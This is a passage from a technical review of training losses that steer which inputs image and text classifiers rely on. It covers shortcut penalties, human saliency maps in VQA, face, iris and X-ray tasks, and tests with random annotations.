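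Penalising one shortcut does not stop a model from using others. In the skin photographs, doctors had often laid a ruler beside a lesion that worried them. By a rough count, rulers or similar measures appeared in 13% of malignant and 5% of benign images. Rieger and colleagues found that their networks used the rulers both with and without the penalty on coloured patches. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches in a similar collection, the maps then highlighted the dark corners of the pictures, which nobody had suspected.

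Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others, as happened in work cited by *MiMu* (2025), a paper on image and text models with several shortcuts at once. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, therefore treats detecting shortcuts as a prerequisite for many of the methods that remove them.

One response is to mark everything except the object as irrelevant, as the plant scientist did with the leaf. This covers unknown shortcuts in the background, but not those on the object. The teacher network of Zhang and colleagues also needs no list of shortcuts, if its small training set is free of them. The search for alternative explanations needs neither a list nor a shortcut-free training set, but an expert must choose between the models.

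More recently, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, moved the penalty from pixels to concepts inside the network. They worked with DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto landscapes. In the 2,066 training pictures, every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, so the labels gave no reason to prefer the bird to the background. To find how the network represents the background, they pasted 64 birds onto both kinds of landscape and took the average difference between the network's internal vectors. With $v$ for this direction, $z$ for the vector of an image and $s$ for the class score, the simplest version of the loss is

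$$L_{\text{attr}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle\nabla s(z),\,v\rangle^2\big]$$

This penalty squares the gradient, as the 2017 one did, but it measures the slope along a concept instead of a pixel. It doesn't need an outline of the bird, and it could in principle reduce reliance on a colour cast or a difference between scanners, which no outline can isolate. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution method.

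The user still has to name the concept and supply examples of it. Fel and colleagues automated this step for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, by identifying the spurious concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal vectors down into many separate features. In a version of the data with a deliberately added confounder, penalising these concepts raised accuracy in the worst-performing group to its maximum.

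When Fel and colleagues penalised a fixed direction representing the background, the network came to represent it along a different direction, which the penalty did not affect. They therefore had to recompute the direction regularly during training, every 100 steps in most experiments.

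## Raising the importance of relevant inputs, from 2018

Ross and colleagues chose a penalty because nobody knows how much importance a relevant input should have. Researchers who wanted to raise importance have handled this in four main ways. Some set a value by hand, and some erase the inputs the map highlights and check whether any evidence is left. Others require relevant inputs to rank above the rest, and still others put the model's map and a human map on a common scale and make them similar.

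### A fixed target for chosen words

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a convolutional network to detect toxic comments and set a target for the importance of certain words. If $G$ is the list of words, $a_i$ the integrated gradient of word $i$ for the probability that the comment is toxic, and $t$ the target, then

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,G}(a_i - t)^2$$

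Only words on the list contribute to the loss. It is a penalty loss when the target is 0 and a raising loss when the target is 1.

A numeric target makes sense here because integrated gradients sum to the change in the output, which is a probability. A score of 1 means that a single word moved the probability from 0 to 1. This target is hard to meet because two listed words in the same comment can't both reach 1 unless other words have negative scores. The loss also pushes a listed word's score toward 1 in harmless comments, where the task loss pushes the probability toward 0.

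Liu and Avci used 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. They first set a target of 0 for words that name a group of people, such as "gay". An ordinary network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. With the loss, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. On artificial sentences that combined each group's name with the same friendly and hostile phrases, the loss raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.952. Replacing all the names with one placeholder also worked fairly well on these sentences, with an AUC of 0.930, but it lowered the F1 score on real comments from 0.728 to 0.607, while the loss raised it to 0.752. One drawback of the loss is that the network also gives a name little weight when someone uses it as an insult.

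They then used a target of 1 for a list of toxic words to help a network with little training data. The average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462 when the network was trained on 5% of the comments, but only from −0.002 to 0.044 with 1%. The loss clearly improved accuracy at both sizes, but the benefit shrank with more data because the ordinary network learned the toxic words by itself. With 1% of the comments, both networks were still less accurate than a simple rule that flags every comment containing a listed word. Someone with a good list and few labelled comments might therefore do better to use the list directly.

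The loss is also slow to compute. Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 gradients per comment, which increased training time from 1 minute to 30. With 10 gradients, training took 6 minutes.

### Erasing what the map highlights

Grad-CAM maps often cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In *Tell Me Where to Look*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted maps that cover the whole object, as a starting point for segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class. They needed no target number because they tested the parts of the image that the map left out.

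Their method computes the Grad-CAM map $A$ for a class in the image, erases the highlighted region, and runs the same network on what remains. The score that the class still gets is the loss:

$$x^{*} = x - T(A)\odot x, \qquad T(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega(A-\sigma)}}, \qquad L_{\text{attr}} = s_c(x^{*})$$

The function $T$ is close to 1 where the map exceeds the threshold $\sigma$ and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\omega$ sets how sharp the boundary is. If the map covers only the bow of a boat, the network can still recognise the boat from the rest, so the loss stays high until the map spreads. This training requires no human annotation, but the formula doesn't keep the map small, so a map that covered the whole image would also give a low loss.

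A segmentation system that started from these maps reached an average IoU of 55.3% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 50.7% when it started from ordinary maps. Li and colleagues also added the squared difference between the map and a hand-drawn mask to the training loss. The IoU rose to 58.3% with masks for 200 of the roughly 10,600 training images, and to 60.5% with 1,464 masks.

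In the VOC photographs, boats are usually on water, so a network can learn to recognise water instead of boats. Li and colleagues collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and tested whether the networks correctly detected the presence or absence of a boat.

| Training | VOC photographs | Boats without water | Water without boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 42% | 30% |
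| Erasing loss | 90% | 48% | 62% |
| Erasing loss and 9 boat masks | 93% | 64% | 68% |
| Erasing loss and 78 boat masks | 94% | 84% | 84% |

Without masks, the erasing loss mostly helped with pictures of water alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the map had expanded to cover both the boat and the water, so the network needed both. Another likely reason is that erasing the boat leaves a picture of water, which the loss trains the network to give a low score. The network still missed about half of the boats on land, because nothing in its training had distinguished the boat from the water around it. A few masks supplied that information. The squared difference also lowers importance outside the mask, so the version with masks is partly a penalty.

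In a second test, a network had to identify the orientation of a nearly symmetrical industrial camera, which depends on small gaps and markings on its surface. An ordinary network was almost perfect on images like its training images, but no better than chance when the viewpoint and background were new. After training with boxes around the markings in 40 of the 700 training images, the network classified every test image correctly.

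### Ranking image regions

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture. Many models rely on the question alone. When asked "What color are the bananas?", they answer "yellow" even if the bananas are green. The VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors) dataset exposes this by making the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to questions that begin "What sport" might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing.

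Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make such models depend more on the picture. Their base model, UpDown, first detects objects and other regions in the image, then uses attention weights to combine their features. The human maps came from mouse tracking on blurred pictures. For each region $k$, let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the average value of the human map inside the region and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it. The region's human importance is

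$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k)+E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

A region with an average of 0.8 inside and 0.1 outside gets 0.89. The model's own importance score for the region is the gradient of the correct answer's score $o$, summed over the numbers $P^k_i$ that describe the region:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^k_i}$$

Human importance lies between 0 and 1, while the gradient can have any size, so HINT compares only the order of the regions. If $M$ is the set of pairs that the two scores rank differently, the loss is

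$$L = \sum_{(j,k)\in M}\lvert \alpha_j-\alpha_k\rvert + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss instead of the attribution loss, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10. For the question about the bananas, suppose the picture has three regions:

| | Bananas | Market stand | Shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human importance | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Gradient before | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
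| Gradient after one step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At first, the bananas wrongly rank 0.3 below the stand and 0.1 below the shopper. The stand and the shopper are in the right order, so the ranking loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Its derivative is −2 for the bananas, which appear in both misranked pairs, and +1 for each of the others. A step of 0.1 gives the values in the last row and reduces the loss to zero. The stand is now exactly as important as the bananas, and the ranking loss has no further effect on it.

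Selvaraju and colleagues had human maps for about 6% of the data. Fine-tuning with the loss raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and maps for 1.5% of the data were enough for a gain of 5 points. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy on questions that ask for a number fell from 12.0% to 10.6%. On the ordinary VQA data, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.9% to 63.4%.

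Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients made the attention more like the human maps, but accuracy on VQA-CP was 39.4%, no better than without the loss. The attention weights only determine how the image regions are mixed before the final layers. Those layers also receive the question, and they can produce an answer from the question alone, however closely the attention matches the human maps. The gradient depends on every layer between the region and the answer, so a loss on the gradient also changes the final layers.

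Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two scores by hiding one region at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. This effect had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. The result agrees with the text experiments in which researchers changed the attention weights and the prediction barely changed.

Even with HINT, agreement with people remained low. On VQA test images, the rank correlation between the model's region scores and human importance rose from −0.09 to 0.18. For a captioning model trained with HINT, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.17, and the captions were about as good as before. People who saw maps from both captioning models found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the original in 33.1%, which is evidence of plausibility.

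The human maps may not explain why accuracy rose. The shortcut on VQA-CP is in the question, but HINT ranks only regions of the picture. The ranking loss is also zero if all regions have the same gradient, so a model that ignored the picture completely would satisfy it. In a later retest, random maps worked about as well.

### Regions that support the wrong answer

A region can be important for the correct answer and even more important for a wrong one. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of a man eating a banana. The model answered "hot dog", which was more common in training, and the banana region influenced this answer most. HINT does not address this, because it uses only the gradients of the correct answer.

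Wu and Mooney start with a set of six regions that probably includes the decisive one. For the correct answer, at least one region in the set must have a gradient as large as that of every region outside it. If $S(a,v)$ is the gradient of answer $a$ for region $v$, summed as in HINT, $a^*$ is the correct answer and $I$ is the set, the loss is

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{v\in I}\sum_{u\notin I}\max\big(0,\ S(a^*,u)-S(a^*,v)\big)$$

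This requires less than a full human ranking and allows for irrelevant regions in the set. The region with the smallest sum, $v^*$, is then used to criticise up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one:

$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

The set $B$ contains those wrong answers, and the weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle". If the model classifies a bathroom as a bedroom, this loss makes the sink count less towards "bedroom" and more towards "bathroom".

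The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP for different ways of choosing the regions. False sensitivity is the share of test questions where the model gives a wrong answer and the key region supports that answer more than the correct one.

| Method | Source of the regions | Accuracy | False sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | none | 39.7% | 35.5% |
| HINT | human attention maps | 47.7% | – |
| Self-critical | human attention maps | 49.2% | 20.4% |
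| Self-critical | written human explanations | 49.5% | 19.6% |
| Self-critical | nouns in the question and answer | 48.5% | 22.6% |

Most of the gain came from the first loss, which reached 47.8% on its own with the written explanations. Adding the criticism raised this to 49.5%. Choosing regions from the nouns in the question and answer instead of human explanations was only one point worse, even though only just over half of the regions matched. Precise knowledge of where people look therefore added little. On ordinary VQA data, where the shortcut still worked, the self-critical models scored about 62.2%, slightly below UpDown's 63.5%.

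### Matching human maps of photographs

The VQA methods used maps for tens of thousands of questions. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps for 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training and testing image classifiers. The maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals the parts of a picture that seem important and a network tries to name the object from those parts. A pixel's importance is the probability that players click on it.

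Fel and colleagues first compared these maps with the gradients of 84 existing networks. They divided the rank correlation by 0.66, the correlation between two random halves of the human players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network matches people as well as people match each other. The highest score was 38%, for an older network called DenseNet-121. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22%, as did a network with 63% accuracy. Part of the score reflects a preference for the centre of the picture. The average of all the human maps, used as a single map for every picture, matched people at least as well as half of the networks did.

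To improve the match, they added a loss called the neural harmonizer. It shifts and rescales each map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, sets negative values to zero, and measures the distance between the two maps. It does this for several copies of the maps, each more blurred and smaller than the last, so that a highlight in nearly the right place still gets some credit. With $g$ for the network's gradient map, $h$ for the human map, $P_i$ for the copy at size $i$ and $z$ for the rescaling,

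$$L_{\text{attr}} = \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(h))^{+}\big\rVert_2$$

Suppose a network's scores for four regions are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the human scores are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. After rescaling and removing negative values, the network's map is 1.26, 0.63, 0 and 0, and the human map is 1.68, 0, 0 and 0. The distance between the maps is 0.76. Training will raise the network's score for the first region and lower its score for the second. The last two regions are below average in both maps, so they add nothing to the distance.

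Multiplying all the network's gradients by the same positive number doesn't change this loss, so the network can't reduce it by responding more weakly to everything, as it can with the gradient penalty.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet, applying the loss only to images with a human map. A vision transformer (ViT) changed the most. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two convolutional networks improved similarly, and a third agreed much better with people but was barely more accurate.

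A further experiment tested the networks' answers instead of their maps. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible, and gave the networks the same task. The accuracy of the harmonized networks, especially the ViT, rose with the number of visible pixels much as it did for people, although training had not required this. So the harmonizer changed both how the networks used the evidence and how their gradient maps looked. But the gains in ImageNet accuracy were measured on ImageNet's own validation images, where any shortcuts in the training images would probably still work.

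Later work in this line has mostly used ClickMe to compare networks. The overview *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the finding that more accurate networks had become less like people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) also finds a growing gap between networks and people. Its best match, a ResNet-50 trained to resist images altered to mislead it, captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Training on human maps is therefore not the only way to bring a network closer to those maps.

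*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same maps to evaluate classifiers that work on compressed codes from another network. The usual gradient would have passed through that other network and might have reflected it more than the classifier, so the researchers had to define a different map for the classifier. Agreement with people therefore depends on both the model and how its map is computed.

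### Human saliency in biometrics and X-rays

A group at the University of Notre Dame developed a similar loss for cases where the test data differ from the training data. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect computer-generated faces. They showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one generated, and asked them to tell which was which and mark the regions that supported their choice. Participants were right 69.2% of the time, while people in an earlier experiment without marking had done no better than chance. The researchers discarded the marks from wrong answers and averaged the rest into maps for 1,821 images.

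The model's map is a class activation map, the sum of the last layer's feature maps weighted by their connection to the class. With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert h-a\rVert^2 - \alpha\log p_y, \qquad a = \sum_k w_k A^k$$

where $h$ is the human map and $\alpha$, initially 0.5, balances the two parts. Unlike Grad-CAM, this map needs no backward pass, because the weights $w_k$ are already part of the network. The squared difference raises importance where people made marks and lowers it elsewhere.

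Boyd and colleagues tested CYBORG on 600,000 faces from six generators, five of which had supplied no training images. It improved the AUC for all four types of network. Ordinary training did not match CYBORG's results even with seven times as many training images. Maps that only outlined the face also helped, but less than the human maps.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, extended the method to detecting fake or abnormal irises and to finding abnormalities in chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the maps came from eye trackers that recorded radiologists during their routine work. The researchers also searched for the best balance $\alpha$ and measure of distance between the maps. The table gives the AUC for DenseNet-121, averaged over ten runs.

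| Task | No maps | Automatic outlines | Human maps, general settings | Human maps, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces | 0.528 | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.714 |
| Irises | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.756 | 0.762 |

The automatic outlines also had their settings tuned for each task, so the last column is the fair comparison. Finer automatic outlines of the face reached 0.670, closer to the score with human maps. Ordinary training, which used no human maps, needed 2.4 times as many iris images and 6.1 times as many X-rays to match training that used them. However, the gain on X-rays was small, and the test images came from the same database as the training images.

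Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, made the iris task harder by testing networks on a type of attack, such as printed irises or artificial eyes, that they had left out of training. They measured the share of attacks that a network accepted as genuine when it was set to reject 1% of real eyes. With ordinary training, this share averaged 77.8% over seven attack types. Human marks, which had helped in the earlier iris experiment, raised it by 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on how much the researchers blurred them. Maps from eye tracking lowered it by 8 to 11 points.

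The network and the form of the loss were the same, so the difference seems to come from the maps. Dowling and colleagues blurred the marks to make them as spread out as the gaze maps, but the marks still did worse than ordinary training, so spread alone doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that people look at fine details that they don't think to mark, or that are lost when they translate what they see into hand movements. The best gaze maps came from viewers' first impressions, with stray glances removed. With these maps, the share of printed irises accepted fell from 55% to 19%, but for another attack, printed irises with patterned contact lenses, it rose from 23% to 39%.

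Dowling and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of large pretrained image models, without human maps. The best classifier lowered the average by only one point. In related work, *AutoSIGHT* (2025) estimates viewers' expertise from their eye movements, so that training can use the gaze of experts. *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience* (2026) puts the human information in the prompts of vision-language models instead of in a loss, so the models don't need retraining when a new kind of attack appears.

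### Shortcuts that remain beside the evidence

Raising the importance of the right evidence can leave a shortcut in place. Suppose a linear model is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the real evidence and $x_2$ is the shortcut. Both are 1 or −1 and always agree in training. If $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$, the shortcut determines the sign of $f$ whenever the two disagree. A ranking loss like HINT's starts at $3 - 1 = 2$ and falls to zero when both weights reach 2. If the two inputs then disagree in testing, $f$ is zero, which favors neither answer.

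A fixed target of 4 for $w_1$ works better when the evidence and the shortcut conflict, because the evidence outweighs the shortcut, whose weight is still 3. But if the evidence is missing or hidden, so that $x_1 = 0$, the answer again depends only on the shortcut. The same can happen with other losses that don't limit importance outside the mask, including a cross-entropy loss for photographs that applies only inside it.

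With weights of 4 and 3, the evidence has 4/7 of the total importance, so a loss on the share of importance inside the mask is still $-\log(4/7) = 0.56$. Training can reduce this loss by lowering $w_2$, but also by raising $w_1$ further and leaving the shortcut unchanged. A penalty on $x_2$ acts directly on $w_2$, if someone has marked $x_2$ as irrelevant.

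## Tests with random and wrong annotations, 2020 to 2022

HINT and the self-critical losses of Wu and Mooney raised accuracy on VQA-CP by seven to ten points, apparently because human annotations had shown the model which regions mattered. But an attribution loss also disturbs training in ways unrelated to the maps, and almost any disturbance might help on a test where the usual answers are wrong. A random-annotation control can separate the two explanations by keeping the loss and the data but replacing the human maps with random or deliberately wrong ones. If accuracy rises just as much, the content of the annotations did not cause the gain.

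### The same gain from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control on both methods in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained the UpDn model on the second version of VQA-CP, then fine-tuned it on the annotated questions. For the inverted maps, they replaced each region's human importance $s$ with $1-s$, so the regions people had ignored scored highest. For the random maps, they drew every score between 0 and 1, either once for all of training or again for each pass through the data. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

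| Maps used in fine-tuning | HINT, training data | HINT, test data | Self-critical, training data | Self-critical, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in each pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

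Maps that change in every pass contain nothing consistent to learn, yet they worked as well as the human ones.

Shrestha and colleagues compared the variants on 5,000 subsets of the test questions using Welch's t-test. Every variant differed significantly from UpDn, but variants of the same method did not differ significantly from each other (all p-values were 0.3 or higher). These differences were at most 0.2 points, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that two methods are equal. The variants also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human maps and HINT with wrong maps were either both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the questions, compared with 84% for HINT with human maps and plain UpDn.

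In Stacey and colleagues' text experiments, by contrast, shuffled targets had lowered accuracy below the ordinary model's. Much of the difference is probably due to how VQA-CP was built.

### How forgetting raises the test score

In VQA-CP, "no" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test questions. UpDn answered 41.1% of the yes-or-no test questions correctly, below the 50% expected from random answers. A network without a bias toward "no" that answered at random would therefore gain about nine points on these questions without using the picture.

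Nearly all of the improvement was on these questions. HINT raised accuracy on them to 65.2% with human maps and to about 67% with inverted or random ones. With human maps, it gained 1.8 points on number questions and 0.3 points on all the rest. Shrestha and colleagues therefore suggest that the losses made the network rely less on the answers that were common in training. The lower training accuracy fits this explanation. So does the drop on VQA v2 from 64.4% to 61.3% with human maps, since the common answers in that dataset are similar in training and testing, and relying on them helps. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQA v2, but they had fine-tuned on all the training questions, not only those with maps.

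If forgetting is enough, a loss without any maps should work too. Shrestha and colleagues tried

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, 0), \qquad \mathrm{BCE}(p,0) = -\sum_k \log(1-p_k)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each possible answer $k$ as a separate decision with probability $p_k$. The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second trains the network to reject every answer, including the correct one. Applying this regulariser to just 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% on the test, and applying it to all of them gave 48.2%.

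It is less clear why this works. With $\lambda = 1$, a network that minimised the loss perfectly would halve the usual probability of every answer, so it would still choose the same one. The benefit must come from what happens during a short, incomplete fine-tuning, and "forgetting" describes the result more than it explains the mechanism.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that the test was easy to exploit because, for each type of question, answers that are common in training are rare in testing, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignores the picture, reads only the first few words of the question, and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It answered 83% of the yes-or-no questions and 49% of the number questions correctly, better than any published method they compared. They also blocked a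 trained network's top-scoring answer, so that it had to give a different one. This raised its yes-or-no accuracy on the test from 43% to 82%, but lowered it from 79% to 44% on questions held out from the training data.

VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers had tuned their settings on the test set. This favours whichever settings most weaken or reverse the patterns learned in training.

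Teney and colleagues point out another possible cause, which is that the answers to the training questions with human attention maps are distributed more like those in the test set. Fine-tuning on these questions might therefore help regardless of what the maps contain. This can't be the whole explanation, because the regulariser also worked on randomly chosen questions.

Shrestha and colleagues also treat the fall in training accuracy as evidence against the methods, arguing that a model that used the right regions should do well on both sets. This is much weaker evidence than the equal results with wrong maps, because a network that gives up a shortcut should lose some accuracy wherever the shortcut works, as the sugar beet network of Schramowski and colleagues did.

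### Correct answers without the right evidence

The human maps had some effect on which regions mattered to the network. The rank correlation between the network's gradients and human importance was 0.01 for UpDn. For HINT, it was 0.10 with human maps, about 0.05 with random maps and about zero with inverted maps. With the self-critical losses, however, the correlation was higher after training on inverted maps (0.06) than on correct ones (0.03).

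Shrestha and colleagues counted correct answers that were improperly grounded, meaning that the region with the largest gradient was not among the three that people considered most relevant. For example, networks trained on wrong maps correctly answered "yes" to "Is this food sweet?" although the regions with the largest gradients contained no food. With human maps, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of the self-critical model's were improperly grounded. Both shares were lower than with wrong maps, so the human annotations had improved grounding.

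Some of these failures may be due to the saliency map, since only about half of the input gradients' energy had fallen on the correct object in CLEVR-XAI.

The human maps may also have helped with harder questions, those that ask for neither yes or no nor a number. On these, the self-critical model scored 48.0% with human explanations and 45.1% with random maps. On yes-or-no questions, it did better with random maps, by 74.7% to 70.3%, so the two differences cancelled in the total. Even on the harder questions, its score with human explanations was less than a point above UpDn's 47.2%.

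Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, later found the same pattern with a different measure of grounding. On VQA-CP, UpDn correctly answered 14% of the questions while relying on the relevant objects and 36% without relying on them. Other shifted tests had the same problem, so a higher score on any of them is weak evidence of better grounding.

### Four ways to use the same mask

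Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, set out to find a method that would pass the random-annotation control. They added four terms to the task loss. Let $x_m$ be the picture with every region outside the mask replaced by a neutral vector, and $x_{1-m}$ the picture with the marked regions replaced instead. With $p$ for the network's probabilities, $y$ for the correct answer, $U$ for equal probabilities on all answers, $a$ for the gradients and $h$ for the human importance scores, the terms are

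$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\log p_y(x_m), \qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p(x_{1-m})\big)$$

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_i (1-m_i)\,\frac{|a_i|}{\lVert a\rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{a\cdot h}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

The sufficiency term trains the network to answer correctly from the marked regions alone. The uncertainty term trains it to assign equal probability to every answer when those regions are missing. The invariance term applies a penalty loss to the unmarked regions. The alignment term raises the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 when they are proportional.

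Suppose a picture contains a sphere and a cube, and the question is whether the sphere is metal or rubber. The right answer is metal. If the network gives metal a probability of 0.6 when only the sphere is visible, the sufficiency loss is 0.51. If it gives metal 0.8 when only the cube is visible, the uncertainty loss is 0.22, because nothing in that picture supports either answer. If the gradients are 0.6 on the sphere and 0.8 on the cube, the invariance loss is 0.8 and the alignment loss is −0.6. Moving all of the gradient to the sphere would reduce the invariance loss to 0 and the alignment loss to −1.

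Only the invariance and alignment objectives act on an attribution map. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives change the input and train the model's output on the changed input, much like the counterexamples of Schramowski and colleagues, so the network can't satisfy them just by changing its gradients.

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on three datasets: CLEVR-XAI, GQA (questions about photographs, with the relevant objects marked) and VQA-HAT, which has the mouse-tracking maps. They made their own shifted test sets, with a different mix of question types and answers from training, and chose settings using separate data. For VQA-HAT, they tested only on the harder questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Changing random masks" uses the sufficiency term with a new random selection of regions each time, so it requires no annotation.

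| Training | CLEVR-XAI, familiar | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 71.4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Changing random masks | 71.7 | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| Self-critical, first loss | 71.5 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 69.7 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

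VisFIS passed the control on all three datasets. It also improved accuracy on familiar data, which forgetting alone would not do. HINT and the self-critical loss gained little or nothing here.

The comparison with random annotations overstates VisFIS's advantage, though. Each question kept the same random mask throughout training, so the sufficiency term trained the network to answer from regions that often contained no evidence. This pushed accuracy below that of ordinary training. The random masks that changed during training are a fairer comparison, and VisFIS beat them by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI under distribution shift.

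Even that figure depends on how the data were split. When Ying and colleagues split CLEVR-XAI at random three more times, VisFIS beat ordinary training under shift by 2.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 points on the original split. With LXMERT, a stronger transformer model, the gain on CLEVR-XAI was 1.1 points.

### Which terms needed the right annotations

Ying and colleagues also trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with fewer terms, and with random annotations for one term at a time. Plausibility here is the rank correlation between the network's map and the human map, multiplied by 100.

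| Terms | Accuracy under shift | Plausibility | Accuracy of full VisFIS when only this term has random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 28.8 | – |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 8.6 | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 28.6 | 44.2 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 16.3 | 36.7 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.6 | 35.7 | – |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8 | 22.7 | – |

The invariance term worked just as well with random masks, so within VisFIS this term seems to act as a general regulariser, with the annotations contributing information through the other terms, mainly sufficiency and alignment. Randomising the masks for all the terms at once would not have revealed this difference.

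The alignment term alone raised plausibility from 28.8 to 37.2 and accuracy by almost five points, as the theory behind HINT predicts. But the most accurate network had a plausibility of 22.7, lower than that of the network trained without annotations. Sufficiency alone also made the map less plausible and the network more accurate. Someone who chose the network whose maps best matched the human ones would therefore not have chosen the most accurate network. This may be partly because a rank correlation also counts the order of the irrelevant regions.

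Reich and Schultz think that such experiments understate what annotations can do. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), they found that the detector that supplies UpDn with objects correctly recognised all the relevant objects for only 30% of the GQA training questions. Researchers also usually mark a detected object as relevant because of its position, but more than half of the objects marked this way were irrelevant. A loss that uses these marks then raises the importance of regions that contain the wrong information.

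They corrected the training inputs by adding the missing objects, and left the test inputs as they were. On shifted test questions with complete evidence, accuracy was 62.5% with the task loss alone, 64.2% with HINT and 68.8% with VisFIS. VisFIS reached only 66.4% when they marked objects by position alone, so accurate annotations made a difference. On VQA-HAT, however, the corrections did not consistently help. Its questions refer less explicitly to particular objects, and its maps have no object labels.

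### When a plausible map goes with a correct answer

Across all of their UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between a network's average plausibility and its accuracy, too weak to distinguish from zero. They then grouped 4 million individual predictions by how faithful the map was, measured by the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the regions it highlighted.

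In the most faithful group, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible maps to about 90% for the most plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility made almost no difference. For instance, one network answered "hot dog" to a question about a different food although its map closely matched the human one.

This also helps explain the weak correlation across whole networks. In the networks with the lowest average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible maps were also in the least faithful group, so the answers behind many of them were still correct. In networks with mid-range plausibility, only 2% of the least plausible maps were in that group, and implausible maps more often came with wrong answers.

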